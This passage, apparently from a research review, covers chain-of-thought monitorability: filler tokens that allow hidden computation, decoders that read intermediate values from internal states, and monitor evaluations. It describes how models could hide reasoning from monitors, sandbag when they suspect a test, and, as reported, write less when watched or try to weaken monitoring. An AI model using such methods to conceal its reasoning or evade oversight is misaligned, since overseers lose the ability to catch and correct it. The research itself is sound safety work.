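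These scores suggest that the Gemini demonstration is unusual, and they are consistent with Qwen3-4B's only partial use of Spanish. Qwen2.5-7B mostly kept to emojis when told to, but it is not a reasoning model. It writes its steps in its ordinary response, where models follow formatting instructions far more easily than in a separate chain of thought. The measurements also differ, because OpenAI counts a chain as a failure if it breaks the rule, while the emoji team focused on whether the answer was right.

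OpenAI takes the low scores as good news, because a model that cannot write its reasoning in lower case when a user asks probably cannot disguise it from a monitor either. Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their control over their reasoning only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised it on the instructions used in the search, but the improvement generalized poorly to new kinds of instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that the tests measure whether a model can obey a user, while the real concern is a model with its own reasons to hide something, and that nobody yet understands why control is so low.

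*The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) found part of the reason models struggle to reason in a required form, which is that much of the difficulty lies in getting started. Qwen3-32B begins its reasoning with the word "Okay" with a probability of 99.9% when it has no instruction about form and 99.4% when it has one. If the instruction is to use capital letters, the first word already breaks it. The instruction does make suitable openings more likely, but not enough for the model to pick one. When the reasoning does begin in the required form, the model can often keep it up. A low score may therefore reflect a habit more than an inability, which is less comforting because the next round of training could change the habit.

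Some of that change may already have happened. Van Deventer and colleagues tested models on eight instructions, and the much larger and newer GLM-5.2 averaged 50% compliance, compared with about 8% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the instructions differ and a chain of thought could earn partial credit.

Van Deventer and colleagues compared how well twelve models could control their reasoning. Models that were good at adding things or changing the style, such as writing in capitals or in Spanish, tended to be no better, and often worse, at leaving things out. More control over style mostly went with higher monitorability, while more control over omission sometimes went with lower monitorability. With only twelve models, these are loose associations, but they make sense because a change of style like capital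 letters leaves the reasoning readable, while an omission removes information from it.

Emoji reasoning looks like a change of style, but it also removes nearly every word, so a model's score on capital letters doesn't reliably predict whether its emoji reasoning would be readable.

The most recent evidence comes from *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude there that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that the institute found recent models better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit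 instructions, so they don't show how often models omit content unprompted.

### No test of a monitor

No published experiment appears to have tested a monitor on emoji reasoning. Researchers on the Qwen2.5-7B project measured accuracy and judged by eye whether the transcripts meant anything. In broader filler experiments, Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler, but none consisted of emojis. The closest were lists of animals, fruits and colours, written as words and identical for every question. They also say that their experiments do not show filler getting past a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

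A useful test would need a model that reasons well in emojis on tasks where it sometimes cheats, and a monitor that must identify when it does. The main difficulty is finding such a model. Qwen2.5-7B did better on school mathematics when it reasoned in emojis than when it answered immediately, but nobody has yet shown a model doing anything more demanding in emojis.

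## Reading hidden computation from a model's internal states

The text doesn't show any computation a model does at filler dots, but that computation leaves values in the model's residual streams, the vectors that each layer reads and updates. Anyone with the model's weights can record these vectors and look for the values. Researchers have recovered most of the hidden intermediate results this way on some tasks, but on others, filler raises accuracy without any sign of hidden work on the question.

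### Early tests on small models

Pfau and colleagues ran an early check on the four-layer model they had trained to solve the puzzle 3SUM, using a version that handled lists of 14 inputs followed by 184 dots. They froze the lower layers and retrained only the final attention layer to answer from a smaller number of dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, whereas the number shouldn't matter if nothing useful happened at the dots. The result fits a model that handles one pair of inputs per dot, since 14 inputs form 91 pairs and such a model would need only about half of the dots.

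To check whether the retrained layer was solving part of the puzzle by itself, the researchers repeated the procedure on lists of ten one-digit inputs, which this kind of model can solve without dots. On these lists, the retrained layer reached 100% with only 2% of the dots, the smallest share they tried. It therefore relied on the dots only when the puzzle was too hard without them. The test shows that the states at the dots contain information needed for the answer, but it doesn't identify that information.

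In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) used the logit lens to look for hidden computation in a model's internal states. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, which shows what next token the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Bharadwaj trained a model of the same design on lists of seven inputs. In the first two layers, the highest-scoring tokens at the dot positions were mostly numbers. Dots began to appear in the third layer and nearly always ranked first in the fourth and last layer, often with a number second. Bharadwaj then made the model write the highest-scoring token other than a dot. The output looked like reasoning steps, and the final "True" or "False" was right far more often than when random tokens replaced the dots. Bharadwaj concludes that the model does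 the reasoning in its lower layers and then overwrites it with a dot.

This is weak evidence about hidden computation. Half of the training examples contained written steps, so the number in second place may just reflect the other format the model learned. Once the model writes numbers, it is producing an ordinary chain of thought, so a correct answer is unsurprising. Pfau and colleagues had found that models could solve lists about this short without dots, so the model may not have needed the numbers.

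### Adding two atomic numbers

Brauer and colleagues examined the internal states of two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Their question about the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (74 + 6 = 80), followed by ten dots, is a useful example for tracing the computation through the layers.

They first measured attention, which each position divides among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to 100%. At the position where the answer begins, 70 to 90% goes to the instructions and solved examples, with or without filler, but filler changes how the rest is divided a good deal. On questions that add a given number to one recalled fact, DeepSeek V3 gave the question 15.8% of its attention at layer 40 when there was no filler. With filler, the question got 3 to 4% at that layer, while the filler got 13% when it was 10 tokens long and 18% when it was 100. The filler positions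 gave 5 to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and late filler positions gave about 20% to earlier filler positions. Information therefore seems to pass from the question to the filler and then to the answer, although attention shares alone can't show what passes or whether the answer depends on it.

The researchers then applied the logit lens at every layer and position, considering only the scores of number tokens. The table shows where each value most often ranked first. It covers the 244 questions, out of 1,000 about two elements, that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots.

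| Value | Position where it is easiest to read | Layer, of about 60 | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number (74) | The label "Filler:" just before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second number (6) | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (80) | Where the answer begins | 59 | 88.5% |

The two numbers appear at nearly the same depth but at different positions, and the sum appears about eight layers later. This fits the theory of filler, since the model can recall both facts in parallel but can only add them in a higher layer. Without filler, the sum also appears where the answer begins, but the two numbers are harder to read from the internal states and don't appear at separate positions.

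When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, it had usually recalled both atomic numbers but failed to add them. Brauer and colleagues pooled the scores from all the dots and found that the top two numbers were exactly the two atomic numbers for 55% of the wrongly answered questions, compared with 34% of the correctly answered ones, probably because no sum took one of the top two places. The correct sum was among the top two for 22% of the correctly answered questions and only 2% of the others. This difference is partly expected, since a model that is about to give the right sum must have computed it somewhere.

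For questions about capital cities, by contrast, the capital's name was harder to find in the model's internal states when the answer was wrong, so the model had sometimes failed to recall it.

The researchers compared filler with a written chain of thought on systems of equations. In the example where bec = 50, the model has to go from 50 to 100, 79, 158 and finally 129. Without filler, these values appear in order at progressively later layers, all at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appear in the same layer order but spread across the dots. In a written chain of thought, each value appears just before the model writes it. The dots seem to give the model more positions for its ordinary single-pass calculation, and there is no sign of a hidden copy of the written steps. This comparison rests on a visual pattern in one task, averaged over 500 questions.

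The logit lens is unreliable in lower layers, which may store values in a form that the final step can't decode. Brauer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis of the two elements with a Jacobian lens, which also accounts for how a change at one layer would carry through the layers above. This showed all three values at the same layers and positions, with frequencies within two points of those in the table. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved Jacobian lens that detected intermediate values more reliably in their tests, though they call the result preliminary.

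### Swapping the dots between two questions

The transplant test checks whether the model's answer depends on the information stored at the dots. As a model processes text, it stores information at each position and layer, which later positions can read through attention. Researchers can run the model on two questions, copy the information stored at the dots from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

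Brauer and colleagues did this with 500 pairs of questions, each pair adding the same number to two different facts. For example, one question might be Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128), and the other Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93 (162). The model reads the Mozart question, but the stored information at the dots comes from the Elizabeth question. If that information includes Elizabeth's age at death, the model should become more likely to answer 162.

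With 100 dots, the donor's answer (162 in this example) rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among all the tokens the model could produce next. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases, and in 22% of cases where it had originally answered the donor question correctly and the other question wrongly. The effect grew with the number of dots.

In the other 87% of cases, the model kept its own answer or gave some third answer, which is not surprising because it could still read the original question. In systems of equations, a transplant changed the answer in 35% of 409 pairs but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so it mostly disrupted the calculation. Still, the donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and general disruption would not raise that particular number.

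A more precise version of the experiment tested whether the values matter at the positions where the logit lens finds them. For example, one question might ask for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon (80) and the donor question for that of iron and carbon (32), so that only the first number differs. The researchers used 50 dots and copied the donor's internal states at all the filler positions, only at those where the lens ranked the differing number first in more than 15% of questions at some layer, or only at the rest.

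| Number that differs | Positions copied | Rise of the donor's answer, in ranks | Donor's answer given outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| First | The 12 where it is readable | 65 | 4.4% |
| First | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| Second | The 16 where it is readable | 49 | 1.1% |
| Second | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Transplanting 12 of the 53 positions had 93% of the effect of transplanting all of them, measured in ranks, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. This is the best evidence that the logit lens picks out values the model uses. The researchers ran the transplants only on DeepSeek V3. Kimi K2 shows the same layout under the logit lens, but nobody has confirmed by transplant that its answers depend on that layout.

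### A decoder that needs no answer key

To find 74 in these experiments, the researchers had to know that they were looking for 74. An auditor usually wouldn't. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a decoder that needs neither the correct values nor any training. It works in four stages:

1. It records the residual stream at every layer and filler position.
2. It applies the logit lens in the upper half of the layers and subtracts each token's average score across all questions. This removes tokens such as "filler" that score highly everywhere.
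3. It adds up each token's remaining scores over all these layers and positions, and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. It gives the list to another language model, the judge, which names the numbers or the thing that the first model was working with. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

One published list starts with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". Further down are "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium". Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. "Californ" may reflect their sum, because californium is element 98.

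The table shows how often the decoder found the right values on questions the model had answered correctly. A value counts as found if it is among the top two tokens of the relevant kind or, when a judge is used, among the judge's first two guesses. When there are two atomic numbers, both must meet this condition.

| Task | Model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
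|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two atomic numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two atomic numbers | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| One letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| One letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

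The decoder succeeds in 82 to 94% of cases with the better judge and in 35 to 85% without a judge. An earlier version of the paper by Brauer and colleagues, which covered only three of the tasks, gives 80 to 95% with the best judge. On the reasoning model Kimi K2.5, the decoder also found both atomic numbers in 80.6% of cases without a judge.

In the equations, the decoder's target is the middle value in the chain, such as 79 in the example above. When a different number came first, it was usually from the same calculation. It was the next value in the chain in 67% of cases and the final answer in another 14%. Only 5% of these misses were numbers unrelated to the problem.

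A capable judge might produce plausible answers from general knowledge, regardless of the list. To test this, the researchers gave the judge the list from a different question, and its accuracy fell to about 1%. They also altered the lists for the questions about two atomic numbers, using Sonnet 4.6 as the judge.

| What the judge received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| The full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
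| Only the numbers from the list | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| The full list, with both correct numbers replaced by random ones | 39.2% | 28.2% |

When the judge saw only numbers, it did no better than the simple rule of taking the top two. It needs words such as "Np" to pick the right numbers, and those numbers usually have to be in the list too. But in 39% of the cases where neither of DeepSeek V3's numbers was in the list, the judge still found both, presumably by working them out from the names of the elements. Those names also come from the model's internal states, so the judge was not guessing blindly. Its score does depend partly on values having well-known names, though, and it added almost nothing in the equations, which use invented variable names and random numbers.

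The judge's instructions for the addition tasks also included two hints: that the list came from a calculation, and how many numbers to look for. On the questions about capitals, telling the judge to look for a city raised its accuracy by up to 13 points.

### When the filler cannot see the question

Filler does not always work this way. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B on counting the variables in a piece of code. A list of animal names as filler helped a lot, while Fibonacci numbers helped only a little. To find out why, they ran the model with Fibonacci numbers but replaced the residual streams at the filler with those from a run with animal names, one layer at a time.

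Replacing the streams at any of the tested layers from 0 to 30 recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy between the two fillers. The recovered share fell to 54% at layer 50, and from layer 70 of 94 onward, the replacement slightly reduced accuracy. Replacing the stream at a single filler position had almost no effect at any layer.

Replacing the residual stream at the bottom of the model is almost the same as replacing the words, because the stream there contains little more than the token itself. The effect of replacing early layers therefore doesn't show that the useful computation happens in them. A second experiment supports this reading. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict the answer from the average of the streams across the filler. At layer 0 the probes did no better than chance, 20%, although replacing that layer recovered 95%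 of the difference. At layer 75 they reached 70% with animal names, 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler. The early states evidently influence a later computation without containing its result, a possibility that Baherwani and colleagues also raise. The decline in recovery after layer 30 suggests that much of the information the answer position needs from the filler has reached it by then.

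The results on four-digit multiplication are harder to explain by hidden work on the question. With no solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with a counting sequence as filler. When the researchers blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, the model still scored 60.7%.

The same pattern appeared in other runs, which makes it less likely that the gain of three or four points in one comparison was a fluke. In one run, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 47.2% with filler, and to 48.8% when the filler could not attend to anything before it. In another, with ten solved examples and random numbers as filler, accuracy rose from 63.9% to 67.0%, and to 67.5% when the filler could not attend to the question.

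In these runs the filler must help in some way other than by working on the question. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the answer position may divide its attention differently, or that it may help for that position to be further from the question, but they have not tested either explanation. At least with counting and no solved examples, blocking the filler tokens from attending to one another reduced the gain from almost nine points to about six, a larger drop than blocking the question caused. The tokens may therefore build up a useful state by attending to one another.

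### Slashes before the question

Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, propose a mechanism that involves no computation at the filler tokens. They put a long row of slashes before the question, so the model can't process the question at those tokens. They tested six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The scores are high enough to suggest that the models still wrote out an ordinary chain of thought after the question.

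All six models improved modestly, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points. The researchers averaged five runs, which reduces noise between runs but does not make up for the small number of problems. The results also depend on the length and type of the filler, and the researchers used lengths that suited the models.

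Their explanation starts from the fact that attention shares add up to 100%. If the slashes together take a tenth, every other token's share shrinks by a tenth. Because the slashes are all alike, they also add nearly the same vector each time. The output of the attention step is therefore slightly scaled down and shifted in a fixed direction.

This output then enters the other main part of the layer, the MLP, which processes each position separately. Shi and colleagues found that in the first layer's MLP, fewer activations (internal values) were close to zero and more were large. They think this shift helps because digits and mathematical operators have many activations near zero, and the shift makes those activations stronger.

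Without the slashes, directly pushing near-zero activations in the first layer away from zero gave similar gains, so filler is not necessary for an improvement of this kind. This does not prove that slashes work the same way, because two different changes can each raise a score by a point or two.

These slashes helped when placed before the question, but other filler placed there did little or nothing for DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The studies used different models and tasks, and only the slashes were followed by a written solution. The evidence therefore suggests that filler helps for different reasons in different cases.

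| Models and tasks | Main evidence | Most likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, recalled facts and equations | Intermediate values at the filler, and transplants in DeepSeek V3 | Work on the question at the filler positions |
| Claude Opus 4.5, arithmetic and multiplication | Filler helps only after the question | Probably the same, but nobody has published a look inside |
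| Qwen3-235B, counting variables | Probes find the answer more easily with helpful filler | Unclear |
| Qwen3-235B, multiplication | The gain survives when filler can't see the question | A change in attention or position |
| Six smaller models, competition mathematics | Slashes help before the question, and shifted activations give similar gains | Possibly a general shift in activations |

The difference matters for oversight because if filler tokens help only by shifting attention or activations, there is no hidden reasoning to find at those tokens.

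### From arithmetic to monitoring

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose intermediate values are single numbers or names, so they could check the decoder's output. An intention to deceive may not correspond to any one token. They think a capable judge might infer the intention from related words in the list, but they have not tried this. The logit lens also misses anything the model computes in its attention patterns, or stores in directions of the residual stream that don't correspond to words.

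The questions in these tests also give enough information to work out every value the decoder recovered. For example, someone who reads the question about tungsten and carbon can work out 74 and 6 without looking inside the model. A monitor would be most useful where the text leaves open what the model is doing, such as whether it solved a task or copied a leaked answer, but the decoder has not been tested on such cases.

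Training also gave none of the models an incentive to hide their computation. Bharadwaj's model learned to write dots in place of steps, but nothing in its training discouraged internal states from which a decoder could read those steps. A model under pressure to evade a decoder might spread a value over many positions or produce internal states that resemble harmless activity. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a better decoder could still read such a model.

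Decoding also requires access to the model's full internal states, so only the companies that develop Claude, Gemini and GPT can try it on those models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritizes this work, partly because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

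Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey thinks such changes make it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. These monitors have a harder task than the judge that looked for two atomic numbers, because they have to find rare misbehaviour among a great deal of ordinary activity, often when its form isn't known in advance.

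## What a monitor reading the text can miss

Developers typically monitor an AI agent with another frontier model that reviews the agent's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute. If that text is a count from 1 to 100, the monitor can easily flag it as odd, but the count reveals nothing about what the agent computed.

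### An odd form with nothing to judge

Suppose a model has to multiply 2,418 by 3,583 and counts to 100 before giving the correct answer, 8,663,694. A few lines of code can flag the count. But Baherwani and colleagues used the same filler for every question, so the count would look the same even if the model had used the extra positions to consider giving a wrong answer.

A monitor can detect that a model may have computed something out of sight, but it has no way to find out what. If the model used an emoji code, the monitor could at least collect many chains of thought and check whether the same emojis go with the same values. A fixed number of filler tokens has no such pattern to find, however capable the monitor is.

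*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. Better monitors help only with that last condition. When a model uses filler tokens to reason, an earlier condition fails because the relevant reasoning never appears in the text.

A monitor may not even see odd-looking text. In most filler experiments the researchers supplied the filler, so a monitor that reads only what the model writes would see an immediate answer. Repeating the question helped Claude Opus 4.5 about as much as counting did, and a repeated question looks harmless. Baherwani and colleagues have not tested whether ordinary reasoning text can serve as filler. If it can, a monitor could read a sensible paragraph and not realize that the model was using those positions for something else. When a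 model solves a problem without any intermediate text, the monitor gets no warning.

### A second condition during multiplication

Baherwani and colleagues tested whether filler helps a model do a second task alongside its main one. They asked Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-235B to multiply two four-digit numbers. In the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions, they told the model to write "N/A" instead of the answer whenever the correct answer met a certain condition.

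In the easiest version, the condition was that the answer is odd. The model should answer 2,418 × 3,583 with 8,663,694, but 2,417 × 3,583 with "N/A", because that product, 8,660,111, is odd. The prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was a count from 1 to 100. The table shows how often the models wrote "N/A" on problems that met the condition.

| Condition | Opus 4.5, no filler | Opus 4.5, filler | Qwen3-235B, no filler | Qwen3-235B, filler |
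|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is odd | 33.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| The answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 8.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| Four times the answer leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Filler raised Opus 4.5's success on the easiest condition by 11 points but did not significantly improve it on the two harder ones. On problems that called for a number, the model multiplied as accurately with the extra instruction to do a second task as without it.

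Qwen3-235B's gains were much larger, but its multiplication became substantially less accurate. Baherwani and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for the condition that made it worse at the main task. The scores in the table don't measure how well Qwen recognized odd answers, because a model that wrote "N/A" every time would score 100%. Counting had also failed to improve Qwen's multiplication with the same number of examples. The filler may mainly have made Qwen more likely to write "N/A".

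The result for Opus 4.5 is more convincing, though it comes from a single experiment. If the researchers used their usual 1,000 problems with random numbers, only about 250 had odd answers. With a sample of that size, chance alone would produce an 11-point gap about once in a hundred comparisons.

It is less clear what the filler helped with. A product is odd only if both factors are odd, so the model only has to check the last digit of each. This should be easy for a model that gets more than 70% of four-digit multiplications right, yet without filler Opus 4.5 wrote "N/A" in only a third of the cases that required it. It may have failed to apply the instruction more often than it failed to work out the condition. A useful control would be a condition that needs no calculation, such as the first number being above 5,000. If filler helped just as much there, it would be improving how well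 the model follows instructions rather than its arithmetic.

In the condition that Baherwani and colleagues call a hidden goal, only the check was hidden. The instruction was in the system prompt and the "N/A" was in the answer, so a monitor with access to both could do the multiplication and determine whether the model had followed the instruction. The experiment also gave the model no incentive to conceal anything. Baherwani and colleagues write that they "do not claim that filler tokens evade a monitor in a realistic misbehavior setting".

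Still, a model that secretly worked against its users would similarly have to do the visible task well while checking, for example, whether this was a good moment to insert an error. Opus 4.5 was slightly better at doing two tasks at once with filler than without it, but only when the second task was very simple.

### Do hard tasks force reasoning into the text?

A plan to deceive would normally take much more than checking two digits, and Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on this. The most severe harms probably need a long series of dependent steps, which a transformer can't complete without writing some of them down. To sabotage research or copy itself out of a company's systems, a model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection. A monitor should find at least part of such a plan in the chain of thought, as long as the model writes ordinary language.

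Korbak and colleagues qualify this argument by noting that the text a hard task requires may be entirely harmless, while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays in the internal states. They also leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, and expect more cases where they don't as people entrust AI systems with more important tasks. For example, an agent that controls a company's payments could do great damage with one transfer.

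The experiments also separate what a model needs to write down from what it merely tends to write down. When a monitor catches a model writing "Let's hack", it is often unclear whether the hack required writing that. If the model only tended to write it, a change in training or circumstances could make it stop. In such cases, harmless text is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, although incriminating text is still good evidence of a problem.

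The filler experiments support the first step of the argument. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored about 51% with filler and 90.6% with written reasoning, which means it could not solve many of the problems without meaningful text. If filler were the only way for a model to hide its reasoning, the argument would look fairly strong.

But models are also getting better at solving problems with no extra tokens, as GPT-5.5 showed by answering arithmetic problems immediately and nearly perfectly. AISI measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

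Human time is a poor measure of serial depth, so this does not mean that Astra can secretly plan for 40 minutes. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes most people a minute or more, but much of the work can happen in parallel, and Opus 4.5 usually does it in a single pass. A student may also spend half an hour looking for an idea that a model recalls at once. No one has measured whether planning against an alert monitor is harder to split into parallel parts than mathematics, or whether it takes fewer steps than a competition problem.

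The cause of the improvement affects whether the trend will continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models are better at reasoning without a chain of thought when their base model, the model as it stands after pretraining, has lower perplexity. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better, which is the goal of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid this source of hidden ability without accepting worse models.

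In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the same link and calls the correlation strong. A correlation across models doesn't prove the link, since newer models differ in many ways at once, but a network that predicts the next token much better has probably also learned to do more computation before writing it.

OpenAI found that some changes in architecture also help. draganover cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which would give it extra depth. But OpenAI's chief scientist says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and GPT-4 solved only 17% of Greenblatt's competition problems when it answered immediately. If the chief scientist is right, extra depth can explain only part of the progress since GPT-4, and models must also be making better use of each layer.

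The argument from necessity therefore still applies to sufficiently long reasoning, but the minimum length is rising. Korbak and colleagues had expected that, as models improved, fewer tasks would require them to reason in the text. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, and sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

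On long tasks, an agent also writes code, messages and notes, which can carry results from one step to the next just as a chain of thought can. A plan could then pass through text that looks like ordinary work. It would still have to be in some text, so a monitor that reads everything the agent writes has a better chance of catching it than one that reads only the chain of thought.

### How to measure monitorability

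A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning when it has the chance, so we can't tell from this ability alone how often monitors fail in practice. OpenAI built its 13 evaluations, which cover 24 test environments, to measure how much a monitor can learn from what models write. The examples below come from the OpenAI evaluations that Van Deventer and colleagues used.

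| Type of evaluation | Situation | What the monitor has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Science questions that come with a hint at an answer | Whether the hint influenced the model |
| Intervention | Instructions that give the model a reason to answer wrongly | Whether it underperforms on purpose |
| Process | Problems that only a few methods can solve | Which theorems the model applies |
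| Outcome | Tasks with essential information missing | Whether the model will mislead the user or admit the gap |

In their tests, Van Deventer and colleagues gave the monitor the chain of thought and some information about the task. They withheld the final answer, so the monitor could not simply judge that.

The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest responses scores 0.72. One that flags every response as cheating scores zero, because it clears nothing. With plain accuracy, a monitor that never raises an alarm can score well if the misbehaviour is rare.

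In December 2025, OpenAI concluded from these evaluations that most frontier reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Monitorability varied with the kind of behaviour, and was very low on Scruples, a set of moral judgements in which a user's suggestion encourages the wrong verdict. So a good average doesn't mean that monitors can detect every kind of motive from the text.

In OpenAI's tests, models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. This finding depends on the models using the extra length for meaningful text, as they did in those tests. Longer filler doesn't help a monitor, because adding more dots adds no evidence.

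Monitors also did better when they were more capable or reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning helped more when they could read the chain of thought. OpenAI takes this as a sign that weaker, trusted models might be able to oversee stronger ones, though this again assumes that the chain of thought contains evidence for the monitor to find.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose at first and then changed little. OpenAI warns that two runs are a small sample and that much larger runs could have a different effect.

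Results for newer models are less reassuring. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI found the monitorability of Astra's reasoning markedly lower than before, and that Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline in Gemini 4 Argon compared with its earlier models. Earlier in 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked well, while listing more than twenty ways they could degrade, but it was less optimistic in its December report.

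OpenAI's November study assessed monitorability indirectly, through how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought and how well it can control what it writes in one. OpenAI calls these imperfect proxies but concludes that, together, they indicate that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. The evidence on control is less settled. In March, OpenAI had found that models lose control over their reasoning with more training after pretraining, whereas the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase that control.

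How much models write down also appears to depend on circumstances. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. But when the agents tried to alter their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent, and the evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. So far, some of the most worrying real behaviour has been accompanied by readable reasoning, even though models have become more able to reason without writing it down.

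None of the monitorability evaluations described here tests filler. In principle, researchers could adapt the tasks with hints by having the model write filler instead of reasoning, then checking whether the hint still influences the answer. It would be useful to measure how much misbehaviour remains possible when the model can't write anything meaningful.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets from OpenAI's evaluations, the code for computing the score, and a method that makes the intervention tests less sensitive to noise. Outside researchers could therefore run such an experiment on open models, where they can also control how the response begins.

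### What developers can do

A developer can treat unexplained filler as a warning. Software can flag long counts, rows of dots or strings of emojis that the task doesn't call for, then hold back the answer and have the model try again in words. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when getting another response takes few resources. Retrying uses extra computing time and causes some delay in harmless cases, such as when a model counts to number a list.

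The second attempt won't reveal what the model computed during the first, but it gives the developer an answer with reasoning to read. The flag also misses filler that looks like normal text. If developers train a model to avoid the flag, they reward normal-looking text, whether or not it is related to the answer.

A monitor can still look at an agent's actions when the text gives it nothing to judge. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include actions, outputs and any other available evidence. If an agent outputs a row of dots and then tries to delete a log file, the monitor can stop the deletion without knowing what the agent was thinking. This works less well when the harm looks like an honest mistake, such as a subtle bug, because the monitor then needs to know the agent's intention. Decoding internal states might help here, but researchers have so far tested the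 filler decoder only on arithmetic and recalled facts.

A monitor can also ask the model what it did. OpenAI asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" after a response, with the original reasoning still in view. This improved monitoring, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the model's answer to the follow-up, without its new chain of thought.

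Follow-up questions are attractive because developers need to ask them only when they want a closer look. OpenAI tried only a few formats and calls the results preliminary. After producing filler dots, a model could still attend to its internal states at those positions, so it might be able to report something about them. But a model's account of its own computation can be wrong even when the model isn't concealing anything, as happened when Claude explained how it added 36 and 59.

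Developers can learn more by testing models with and without written reasoning, as Korbak and colleagues also recommend. If a model can plan a kind of sabotage only by writing the plan out, and fails with every filler the testers try, harmless text is some reassurance against that sabotage. It is very little reassurance if the model can also succeed when answering immediately.

These tests take a lot of work. Testers have to run each task with an immediate answer, with filler and with written reasoning. They need more than one kind of filler, because Qwen3-235B could gain or lose accuracy depending on the filler and the number of examples. They also need new tasks whenever a model can solve the old ones, and they have to write tasks that resemble dangerous behaviour, where right answers are harder to define than in arithmetic.

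A model might also underperform on purpose if it recognizes the test. In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. This doesn't mean it underperformed, but it makes a failure without written reasoning weaker evidence that a model can't do the task. A success is more informative, provided the testers can rule out written reasoning that they don't see.

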